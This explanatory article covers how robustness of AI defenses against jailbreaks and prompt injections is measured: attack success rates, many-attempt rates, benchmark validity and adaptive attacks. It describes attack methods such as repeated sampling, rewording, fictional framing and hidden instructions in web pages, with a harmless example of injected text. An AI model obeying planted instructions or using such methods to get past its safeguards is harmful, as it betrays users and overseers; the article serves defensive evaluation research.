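# Measuring defense robustness by coverage of attack paths rather than success rates

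## What does an attack success rate measure?

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests or actions that attackers get an AI system to carry out in a test of its defenses. Researchers use it mainly for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and for agents, which are language models that can also take actions for a user, such as reading email, browsing the web and running code. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and many add filters that screen inputs and outputs. Testers then attack the system, a practice known as red teaming, and count how often they succeed.

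*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both human experts and attack algorithms can consistently get around the safeguards of the most advanced systems, although developers have greatly raised the effort this takes. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reports that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half of the time when they had 10 attempts. The number of attempts matters as much to that finding as the success rate.

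### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack through the user's own prompts that is "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". For example, a school's AI mathematics tutor may be allowed to give hints but not final answers. A pupil who rewords a question until the tutor gives the answer has jailbroken it.

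In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party and the user is the victim. The attacker plants an instruction in material that the system will read, such as a web page or an email. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize a recipe from a web page where the owner has hidden a line telling any AI to end its response with a poem. The injection succeeds if the summary ends with the poem. A criminal would use the same method to ask for a payment or a password.

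Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive data and instructions through the same channel, as NIST explains. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) divides this input into the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, and the data the system picks up along the way. A model should follow the first two and ignore any instructions in the data, but it has to work out which text is which. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, put prompt injection at the top of its August 2026 list for language-model applications. It ranked first for the third year running, despite a fairly low number of recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

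Definitions of prompt injection vary. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) counts jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection, while NIST distinguishes direct injections, typed by the user, from indirect ones, planted in outside material. For measurement, the useful distinction is between attacks by the user and attacks by someone else, because they require different tests.

### The parts of a test

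A test starts from a list of goals, each a harmful request or action that the attacker tries to get the system to carry out. Goals are also called behaviors or base prompts in benchmarks, which are published sets of test cases. The jailbreak benchmark that Luo and Han use has 100 goals. In tests of agents, each goal is paired with an innocent task the user requested. AgentDojo, the standard research benchmark for prompt injection, has 949 such pairs in the version that Damianakis and Psounis attacked.

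A technique is one distinguishable way of attacking, such as a kind of rewording or a place to hide an instruction. The number of techniques depends on how finely one divides them. The taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis use has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and then 132 sub-techniques. An attack path is a technique, or a combination of techniques, that an attacker uses to reach a goal in a particular system. An attempt is one query to the system and its response. With an agent, an attempt can be a complete run of the user's task, which takes far more resources than an attempt on a chatbot.

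The system under attack usually includes defenses and settings as well as a model. Luo and Han list six stages at which a developer can place a defense: training, screening the input, rewriting the input, intervening while the model generates its answer, revising the output, and screening the output. The most important setting is the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. With some randomness, the model can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. A success rate therefore applies to the whole configuration, which the model's name alone does not identify.

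A judge, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, then decides whether each attempt succeeded. For agents, this can be fairly mechanical, since a program can check whether the agent sent the forbidden message. It is much harder to decide whether a paragraph of text gives real help with a crime, and automated judges count some failed attempts as successes and some successful ones as failures.

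An attack success rate depends on the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. NIST's categories include attackers who can only send queries, those who can alter documents the system will read, and those who can change the model itself. Attackers' knowledge ranges from complete access to the model's inner workings ("white-box") to almost none ("black-box"). In Damianakis and Psounis's tests, the attacker cannot see inside the model and is not told about its defenses, but does learn the user's current task and, after every attempt, whether it worked. One configuration allows up to 529 attempts per scenario. Damianakis and Psounis call this setting deliberately permissive and warn that the resulting rates do not estimate the risk from real-world attackers, who seldom know so much. They use it to find out whether any attack still works against a system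 that resists the familiar ones.

### From one attempt to many

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a published attack success rate is normally the fraction of goals that the attacker achieved, although the name suggests the fraction of attacks that succeeded. The two fractions are equal when the attacker makes one attempt per goal, but when there are several, testers need a rule for deciding from the results whether the goal counts as achieved.

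ASR@1 is the single-attempt rate: the expected share of goals achieved when the attacker tries each goal once. ASR@N is the share achieved at least once in N attempts. In symbols, let s(g, n) equal 1 if the judge counts attempt n at goal g as a success, and 0 otherwise. For a test with G goals,

ASR@N = (1/G) × Σ max[s(g, 1), s(g, 2), …, s(g, N)],

where the sum runs over the goals. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, define it as the expected value of this quantity, since a rerun of the test would give slightly different hits.

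An invented example with four goals and five attempts at each shows the difference.

| Goal | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Five of the twenty attempts succeeded, so the average over attempts is 25%, which is also the best estimate of ASR@1. Three of the four goals were achieved at least once, so ASR@5 for the same twenty responses is 75%. Luo and Han describe another rule, which counts a goal as achieved if any of several variants of an attack succeeds. Their own score combines variants and repeats within a fixed query budget.

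How fast can repetition raise the rate? Take a single goal, and suppose that each attempt at it succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened on the attempts before. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Since the attempts are independent, the probabilities multiply, and all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

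Suppose p is 1%. A test with one attempt will record this goal as safe 99 times out of 100. The attacker's chance of success rises to about 10% with ten attempts and about 50% with 69. At 100 attempts it is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and at 392 it is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because the designers of an earlier jailbreak had drawn that many responses for every request.

The formula implies that a defender must reduce p to about one in 100,000 to hold an attacker with 1,000 attempts to a 1% chance of success. Halving p roughly doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs, which is little protection against someone who has automated the work. Feng and colleagues describe attackers who run thousands of attempts in parallel until one elicits a harmful response. Such attackers often don't need much skill. A Best-of-N attack, for example, varies a request at random until one of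 N attempts works.

Real attempts satisfy the two assumptions only roughly. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. An attacker who sends identical text to a system with no randomness gains nothing by repeating it, which is why *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) treats a Best-of-N figure as meaningful only if the attempts differ. Because goals differ in difficulty, substituting a benchmark's ASR@1 for p does not give its ASR@N. The formula is still a good guide to the size of the effect. If it held exactly, a success probability of only about 7% per attempt would produce the International AI Safety Report's "around half" in 10 attempts.

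### Why one working path is enough

An attacker can get many chances by repeating one technique or by switching to others. Only one path has to work for the attacker to succeed, so the defender has to block every path. For prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis state that a system is robust only if it resists every technique.

If a defender is 95% sure of having blocked each of 34 techniques, and those judgments are independent, the chance that all 34 are blocked is 0.95^34, or about 17%. A low average attack success rate doesn't help much either. A system that always stops 33 techniques but never stops the last one has an average attack success rate of 3% across techniques, and an attacker who knows the right one will get in every time.

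The attacker still has to find that path. Searching costs money, and every failed attempt against a live service risks detection, as Damianakis and Psounis observe. But testers also search under limits, often tighter than the attacker's. NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate the vulnerabilities open to people with "more time, resourcing, or luck".

### Coverage and what a single rate hides

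If one open path is enough for an attacker, testers should know how many paths they examined and how many were open. Such measures are called coverage, a term with several meanings. Goal coverage is the share of goals broken by at least one tested technique. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) calls this union coverage. Technique coverage, which Damianakis and Psounis report alongside the success rate, is the share of listed techniques that succeeded at least once. Test coverage is the share of listed techniques, or combinations of them, that a test tried at all. It can be low. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) found that three leading benchmarks together cover at most 6 of the 24 cells in a grid of attack targets and techniques.

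Some papers also use "coverage" to mean ASR@N. The usage comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a paper on problem-solving, where it means the fraction of problems that at least one of a model's sampled answers solves. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports ASR at 100 attempts as "coverage". *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) prefers "success rate", on the ground that "coverage" implies each request is either broken or not. A more practical objection is that a tester can reach 100% "coverage" in this sense by repeating one technique often enough, without learning anything about the others.

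A single success rate doesn't show how many tries the testers allowed, which paths they tried, or who judged the output. Any of these can change the rate substantially. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2-7B, an open model from 2023, 50 harmful requests with no rewording or other trick. When the model answered each request once, none of their three automated judges counted any successes. When it answered each request 100 times, a language model applying a detailed scoring guide counted half of the requests as successful.

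The choice of paths matters in the same way. Maple and colleagues ran one automated jailbreak with three different sets of instructions against Mistral-7B, another open model of that generation. The best version broke 69% of the requests, and the three together broke 88%. Reporting only the best version would have missed the 19% of requests that only the other two broke.

Nguyen and colleagues also scored the Llama 2 answers with their other two judges. The success rate was 80% with a trained classifier and 100% with a keyword check, which counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Some of the answers that passed the keyword check were incoherent. An informal reading by hand gave a rate of roughly 42%.

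## When can two attack success rates be compared?

People publish attack success rates mainly so that others can compare them. A developer wants to show that a new defense made a model safer, and the inventor of an attack wants to show that it beats older ones. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of these comparisons are unsound because the two rates measure different things or at least one is a poor measurement.

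### What a rate estimates

Their argument starts with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% of patients on the standard one. This difference is a fact about the patients in the trial. To conclude that the new treatment is better, doctors must generalize to other patients and must have measured the same outcome in both groups. If they had followed the patients on the new treatment for only two years, the comparison would be invalid, however many patients took part.

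An attack success rate also estimates a quantity beyond the test, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability. This probability depends on four choices. Three belong to the threat model in their framework: the success criteria, which determine which responses count as harmful; the goal distribution, which defines the range of requests the result should cover; and the conditions, which cover the attacker's knowledge, access and resources. The fourth is the rule for combining attempts. If testers change any of these choices, the rate estimates a different quantity under the same name.

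A test only approximates the choices behind it. Its list of goals stands in for the whole distribution, and its judge stands in for the success criteria. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two conditions for a meaningful comparison:

- **Conceptual coherence:** it makes sense to compare the quantities that the two rates estimate.
- **Measurement validity:** each rate measures its own quantity accurately.

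An attack success rate can be precisely defined and still not be useful. Testers could define a harmful response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and count such responses without error, but the rate would have nothing to do with safety. Running the same test on two systems is also not enough to make their rates comparable. A judge may make more mistakes on one model's outputs than on the other's, so two equally vulnerable models can get different scores.

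### 392 responses against one

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced the Generation Exploitation attack. This attack leaves the request unchanged and varies only the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues compared it with GCG, an attack that automatically searches for text to add to the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported a success rate of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

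The two figures measure different things. For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran 500 search steps on each request and drew a single response to the final version. For Generation Exploitation, they drew 8 responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392, and the judge ruled on that one. The 0.89 is therefore close to the share of goals achieved at least once in 392 attempts, while the 0.31 is a single-attempt rate. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 chances too, for example by judging responses to 392 of the 500 versions from its search. The published figures don't show which attack would have done better in that test.

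Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the sampling experiment with the same 100 requests, drawing 49 responses to each request at every setting to calculate a single-attempt rate and an any-of-49 rate. On the 13B model, the single-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. Most of the apparent gain came from combining randomness with many attempts. On the 7B model, the single-attempt rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings alone also had some effect.

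Randomness can raise the any-of-49 rate without changing the average single-attempt rate, because it spreads the successes over more goals. In an invented example, a model with no randomness always complies with two of ten goals and never with the other eight. Its single-attempt and any-of-49 rates are both 20%. If some randomness makes the model comply 80% of the time with those two goals and 5% of the time with each of the others, the single-attempt rate is still 20%, but the expected any-of-49 rate is 94%.

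In 2024, Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models. They allowed each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request but tried each unmodified request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each unmodified request 50 times on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the comparison, and got a success rate of 0.83. The best jailbreak had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others had scored below 0.6.

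This does not establish that repetition works nearly as well as the best jailbreak. The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two to agree on most responses. Chouldechova and colleagues also set the temperature at 2.0, twice the highest value Huang and colleagues tried. They used Huang and colleagues' classifier as the judge. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled unmodified requests, that classifier counted far more successes than their stricter judge did, so the 0.83 is probably too high. All of these models are several years old. But the experiment shows that a new attack needs a fair baseline. Both groups recommend testing unmodified requests with the same number of attempts as the attack.

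Unequal numbers of attempts can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on 50 requests to Vicuna-7B, another older open model. One attack, DeepInception, places the request in a fictional scenario, and the other repeatedly rewords it. With up to 25 responses per request for rewording and one for DeepInception, rewording succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. With up to five responses per request for each attack, rewording succeeded on 16% and DeepInception on 66%. The second comparison also cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

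*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate. The comparison then shows which attack succeeds more often for the same effort, or which needs less effort to reach the same success rate. Counting responses only roughly matches budgets, since some attacks use additional models to write or score their attempts. Readers often can't adjust for this themselves because, as Chouldechova and colleagues found, papers frequently define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code.

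### Three rules for combining attempts

The mean, any-of-N and all-of-k are three ways to combine repeated attempts. The mean estimates ASR@1, and any-of-N gives ASR@N. All-of-k counts a goal as achieved only if all k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of that is p^k. For the ten invented goals, the rules give these results:

| Combining rule | No randomness | Some randomness |
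|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20% | 20% |
| Any of 49 | 20% | 94% |
| All of 10 | 20% | 2% |

The mean is the right figure when an attacker has one chance with each victim. For example, if many users' assistants each read a web page with a hidden instruction once, the mean estimates the share that will follow the instruction. Any-of-N applies to an attacker who can retry freely and recognize a success, such as a user trying to jailbreak a chatbot. All-of-k applies when every attempt has to work, as when a harmful project needs the model to comply at each of k steps. All-of-k is also useful to developers, because a jailbreak that works every time is easier to reproduce and fix.

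Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose an all-of-k measure in *The Great Pretender* because published jailbreaks with high reported success rates worked only about half the time when they tried them. A jailbreak that works 50% of the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts but a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten. They tested four attacks on five open models, and success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. They conclude that single verdicts inflate the success rate.

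However, their experiment mostly measures the judge's consistency, because the ten verdicts came from repeated calls to a judge whose output was random. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, the rate for ten verdicts equaled the rate for one. With a very random judge, one attack's all-of-10 rate dropped from 86% to 32%. Even a fairly good judge can cause such a drop. If it misses a harmful response one time in ten, and its errors are independent, it will label that response harmful ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Any-of-N has the opposite weakness, because every additional response gives the judge another chance to report a false success.

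A low all-of-k rate is not evidence of safety, because it can result from an inconsistent judge or from jailbreaks that work only some of the time, which are still dangerous if the attacker can retry. Attackers can also select for consistency. When Monteuuis and colleagues kept only jailbreaks that had passed ten checks in a row during the search, the later all-of-10 rate rose by 12 to 30 points.

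Papers do not use consistent names for these rules. Some use "Top-1" for the share of goals that at least one version of an attack achieves, while GPTFuzzer, a 2023 attack paper, uses it for the success rate of the single best version. The two figures can be far apart, as they were in the Mistral-7B experiment by Maple, Kumar and Tapwal. Rates also depend on whether testers scored the attack on the same goals the attacker used to tune it, since success is easier on those than on new goals.

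### Goals that are not harmful

A test can use the right combining rule and still be invalid because of its goals. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, ten for each of 16 categories. The unmodified requests succeeded on the first attempt 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% of the time on Vicuna-7B. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94%.

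Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. Some of those on adult content asked for tips on using dating apps, or how a website's paid subscription works. For political activities, Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that complying would be a clear violation for one request, borderline for seven, and clearly not a violation for two. Many of the requests only asked whether the model could do something. In the sample answers from Llama 3 that Chu and colleagues published, the model refused the one request that was a clear violation.

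The same 160 requests produced the 0.83 for plain repetition, which is another reason to think that figure too high.

Harmless requests in a benchmark can make a comparison unfair even when both models get the same ones. Suppose half of a benchmark's goals are harmful and half are not. A model that refuses the harmful ones and answers the rest gets an attack success rate of 50%, while a model that refuses everything gets 0%, even though the two are equally safe and the first is more useful.

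Some goals are harmful only by certain standards. Beyer and colleagues point out that AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, includes questions about drugs that are illegal in some countries but not in others. They recommend restricting benchmarks to content that most or all developers consider harmful, so that a model does not lose points for answering requests its developer chose to allow. The severity of requests can also differ between categories. If attacks succeed more often on political goals than on criminal ones, the model may be weaker against political attacks, or the political requests may be milder.

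A good set of goals can also lose its value once developers train on it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, tested this by training two older models on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful goals. They reported that the average attack success rate fell by 28 points on HarmBench and by 26 points on a new set of goals. The second drop would mean the models had learned more than the benchmark's particular requests, but the figure is doubtful because one model's thirteen results on the new goals are all identical to the other model's results on HarmBench, which looks like a copying error. The trained models were still easier to attack than the two newer models in the comparison, so exposure to the benchmark probably does not explain all of the newer models' advantage.

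### Noise and small differences

According to Beyer and colleagues, most jailbreak benchmarks contain only 100 to 500 goals, and researchers often use a smaller selection, with 40 or 50 goals in some of the cited papers. If an attack achieves 75 out of 150 goals, its measured success rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. For 25 out of 50, the interval is about 36% to 64%. If two attacks are tested on separate samples of 50 goals, their rates must differ by roughly 20 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Testing both on the same goals helps, since neither can benefit from an easier sample. More attempts at each goal don't remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the small number of goals.

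The interval covers only one source of error. It is valid only if future requests resemble those in the benchmark, and it doesn't account for differences in test setup. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable setups that differed in details such as message formatting and numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. If two papers report 71% and 85% for the same attack and model, the gap may be due entirely to such details.

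Setting a model's temperature to 0 turns off random sampling, but it does not make a test exactly repeatable. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at this setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave matching answers 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5%.

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small tests let researchers try ideas quickly and cheaply, and that 50 goals are enough to reveal a large effect. The reversal that Nguyen and colleagues found on 50 goals involved gaps of 32 and 50 points, which are too large to blame on the choice of goals. However, they did not repeat the full experiment to see how much the results vary between runs. A five-point lead on 50 goals is weak evidence. One verified success is enough to show that a vulnerability exists.

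### Do more measures solve the problem?

Xu and colleagues propose replacing the single success rate with the Security Cube, a framework with seven measures for attacks, three for defenses and four for judges. They propose this because 20 of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys they reviewed assessed attacks by success rate alone. Two attacks with equal rates can differ in the resources they need, in consistency and in how well they work on other models, and a defense that stops every attack may also make the model less useful.

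Some of the measures add information that success rates don't capture. For example, the framework records how many tokens (words or pieces of words) an attack makes models process. Across 13 attacks on Llama 3 8B, this ranged from about 900 to about 444,000 tokens per goal.

Several of the other measures are calculated from success rates, so they have the same problems and sometimes add new ones. For example, Xu and colleagues define an attack's stability as the standard deviation of its success rates across goals, with lower values meaning a more reliable attack. An attack that always fails has a standard deviation of zero, so it counts as perfectly stable. In their experiment, they made ten attempts at each of twelve questions and appear to have taken the standard deviation of the ten results, which is √(p(1 − p)) when a share p of them succeed. This gives 0.3 for both one success in ten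 and nine in ten. By this measure, DrAttack is much more stable than ReNeLLM (0.12 against 0.44), but DrAttack succeeded only 26% of the time, while ReNeLLM had the highest average success rate of all 13 attacks, 67%.

The measures of how well an attack carries over to other models have similar flaws. The concentration index sums the squares of each model's share of an attack's total success, so a low score indicates an attack that works broadly. An attack with the same success rate on ten models scores 0.10, the best possible value, whether that rate is 90% or 1%. The transfer ratio divides an attack's success rate on a new model by its rate on the model it was built for. DrAttack had the highest average ratio, 2.62, although it succeeded on new models only 11% of the time. The framework scores defenses by the relative reduction in the success rate. A defense that cuts the rate from 90%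 to 9% gets the same score as one that cuts it from 10% to 1%, though the first leaves nine times as many goals exposed.

Nguyen and colleagues also favor reporting several quantities separately, including how harmful the responses are and the resources needed to obtain them. They suggest plotting success against the number of attempts, which would let readers compare two attacks at the same budget. For Security Cube, Xu and colleagues ran each attack with its original settings, except that they limited multi-turn attacks to 20 turns. Readers can see that the budgets were unequal but can't adjust the results to compare attacks at the same budget.

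Additional measures also don't help if the underlying rates are unstable. Xu and colleagues report two sets of HarmBench results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The success rate of an attack called Flip is 26.5% in the first set and 5% in the second, while AutoDAN-Turbo's is 18.5% in the first and 37% in the second. Flip therefore appears to be the stronger attack in only the first set, even though the attacks, model and benchmark have the same names in both.

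## Should a defense be scored by its average or its worst case?

Testers who try several attacks on one defense get several success rates and must decide which to put in the headline. Suppose two defenses face the same four techniques, and each loses the following share of the goals:

| | Technique 1 | Technique 2 | Technique 3 | Technique 4 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
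| Defense B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

The averages match, and an attacker who picks one technique at random does equally well against both defenses. An attacker who knows the best technique, or can find it by trial, achieves 10% of the goals against A and 40% against B. (Someone who tries all four techniques on every goal might reach 40% against A too, if each technique breaks different goals.)

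### What each score measures

Write r(a) for the share of goals that attack a achieves against a given defense. For a fixed set of K attacks,

average = (1/K) × Σ r(a)

worst tested = max r(a),

where the sum and the maximum run over the K attacks. The true worst case is the highest r(a) over every attack that the threat model allows, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. The average can't exceed the worst tested rate, and the worst tested rate can't exceed the true worst case.

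Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, drew a similar distinction for image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An ordinary test gives an unbiased estimate of average performance, but a test against one particular attacker underestimates the worst case because it misses whatever that attacker failed to find. They call the shortfall the system's "obscurity" to the attacker. Nobody can calculate it exactly, since that would mean searching every possible input. Apart from sampling error, a worst tested rate of 40% proves that the true worst case is at least 40%, but the true figure could be higher, so Defense A's true worst case could be higher than B's.

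Testers can also change the average by changing the list of techniques. If they add four old techniques that both defenses always block, both averages fall from 10% to 5%, although neither system is any safer. Adding techniques can raise the worst tested rate but cannot lower it.

### Lessons from image classifiers

Very small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. During the 2010s many groups proposed defenses and reported good results against the attacks then available. Uesato and colleagues (2018) tried stronger attacks on five of these defenses. One defended classifier had correctly labeled 75% of the test images under the original attack but labeled none correctly under the stronger one, and another fell from 75% to below 10%. The exception was adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on attacks against itself. Its accuracy started at 47% and barely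 fell. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a leading conference and found that seven relied on an effect that hampered standard attacks but left the underlying weakness in place.

Researchers concluded that testing a defense requires adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed or tuned against that particular defense. Known attacks are not enough, because their inventors tuned them to older systems. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) turned this into guidelines, which recommend that designers state a threat model, assume the attacker knows how the defense works, and then try as hard as they can to break it themselves. The assumption about the attacker's knowledge comes from cryptography, where users may keep a key secret but can't count on keeping the design secret.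 The guidelines also recommend checking that the adapted attack does better than any generic one, as it should if it was adapted properly.

The share of new defenses that faced adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They then took thirteen recent defenses and got around every one, although the designers of almost all of them had run adaptive tests. Many designers had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defense, even though the tools for a better test already existed. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since each defense needs its own.

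### "The Attacker Moves Second"

Research on language models largely dropped this practice. Most designers of defenses went back to testing against fixed lists of known attacks, or ran a generic attack program with a small budget. There were early signs that these tests overstated how well the defenses worked. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues tested eight published defenses against prompt injection in 2025 and got past each one more than half the time.

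The largest test followed in October 2025, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (*The Attacker Moves Second*). Some of these defenses add protective instructions to the prompt, some retrain the model, some filter its inputs or outputs, and some rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Nasr and colleagues work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, so the criticism came partly from companies that build the models.

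They used four families of adaptive attack. The first uses the model's internal calculations to guide changes to the text, the second trains an attacking model through trial and error, and the third has a language model revise its earlier attempts. The fourth is human attacks, which they collected through an online competition with 40 challenges, $20,000 in prizes and over 500 participants. No defense faced all four families, and for each defense they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work.

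Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, where the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. They succeeded in 96% of cases against MetaSecAlign, a training method whose designers had reported 2% on AgentDojo. PIGuard, a filter, held up better than the other filters, but attacks still succeeded in 71% of cases. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand. Manual checks matter because an attack program that learns from an automatic score can learn to raise the score without doing any harm, as happened in one of their runs.

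They warn readers not to rank the defenses by these numbers. They kept each defense's original benchmark where they could, so the goals and attacks differ. The underlying model also matters. Spotlighting, which marks text by its source, failed in 99% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47% with GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5 Mini with no added defense failed in 75%, so Spotlighting may have helped it somewhat, although the results of this attack vary considerably from run to run. The experiment does establish that the original tests greatly understated the worst case.

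The competition also gives evidence on whether adaptive testing can be automated. People and the search program both attacked the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The comparison favors the people, since hundreds of them took part and the program ran once. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios, and the program beat two of them. Tramèr and colleagues' view that adaptive attacks need a human now looks too strong, but testing with the program alone would have missed weaknesses in nearly a third of these scenarios.

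### Adaptive tests of defenses in 2026

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims, and other work on defenses that year shows the practice becoming established. The results are more mixed than in 2025, partly because some defenses withstood the attacks and partly because some tests were weak.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains two small open models to check, before each action, whether it follows from the user's own request. It tests them with six adaptive attacks on 40 AgentDojo cases. The average attack success rate was 2.9% on Qwen3-4B, where the worst attack reached 7.5%, and 3.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, where the worst reached 5%. These rates are low, but they come from few cases. The 7.5% is three successes out of 40, which is consistent with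 a true rate close to 20%.

He and colleagues also tested seven earlier defenses. On both models, PIGuard had the lowest average of the seven under fixed attacks and the highest under adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B its average rose from 3.3% to 33.8%, slightly worse than no defense. Most of this change probably comes from the attacks. Although the adaptive attacks ran on cases chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable in them, that model's average hardly differed between the two tests (33.3% and 32.1%).

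A second approach puts the defense outside the model, in a program that checks each action against fixed rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system, Progent, with a small open model. Progent cut the average success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack, written with the defense in mind, succeeded 2.6% of the time. By the 2019 guidelines, that last figure is a warning sign, because an adaptive attack that does worse than generic ones is probably a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues present the result as one small data point and note that they used a single handwritten template.

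In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave a model three secrets to protect and attacked nine configurations with a program that learned from its failures. After 25 rounds of ten attacks, none of the five single defenses that relied on a model had failed completely. By round 277, all five had reached the leak score the testers treat as critical. An output filter, which blocks any response containing text from the developer's instructions, leaked nothing in at least 15,000 attacks. However, the scoring program also looked for exact text from those instructions, so it could hardly have recorded a leak that got past the filter. Most of the team work for Swept AI, whose testing tools the paper recommends.

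A test can also contain mistakes that adaptive attacks don't reveal. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) kept the attack, prompts, defense and judge the same and changed only which text the defense could read during scoring. The defense's benefit was statistically significant in three of four comparisons with one choice of text, and in none with another.

### When an average is the right score

Most people who use an AI system are not attacking it. To measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people who never asked for it, a developer should sample ordinary conversations and take the average. A single failure that only a determined attacker could produce is little evidence of the risk to those users.

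However, this argument supports a different average from the one in most papers on attacks, which is taken over a list of jailbreaks. Ordinary users do not draw techniques at random from such a list. Even for accidents, averages can miss rare disasters. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion uses. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but someone deliberately looking for it might succeed.

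Averages can also describe attackers who don't adapt. Suppose only one attacker in ten knows the fourth technique in the example, and the others use the first three. Defense B then loses 4% of goals and A loses 10%, so B is the better choice. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. The calculation holds only while attackers keep using the same techniques, and a working jailbreak is easy to copy.

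A defense can also make a system worse at ordinary tasks. Carlini and colleagues allow that any such loss may be too much when attacks are unlikely and their consequences mild. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, adding PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%, so a developer who chose it for its worst-case score alone would have a much less useful product.

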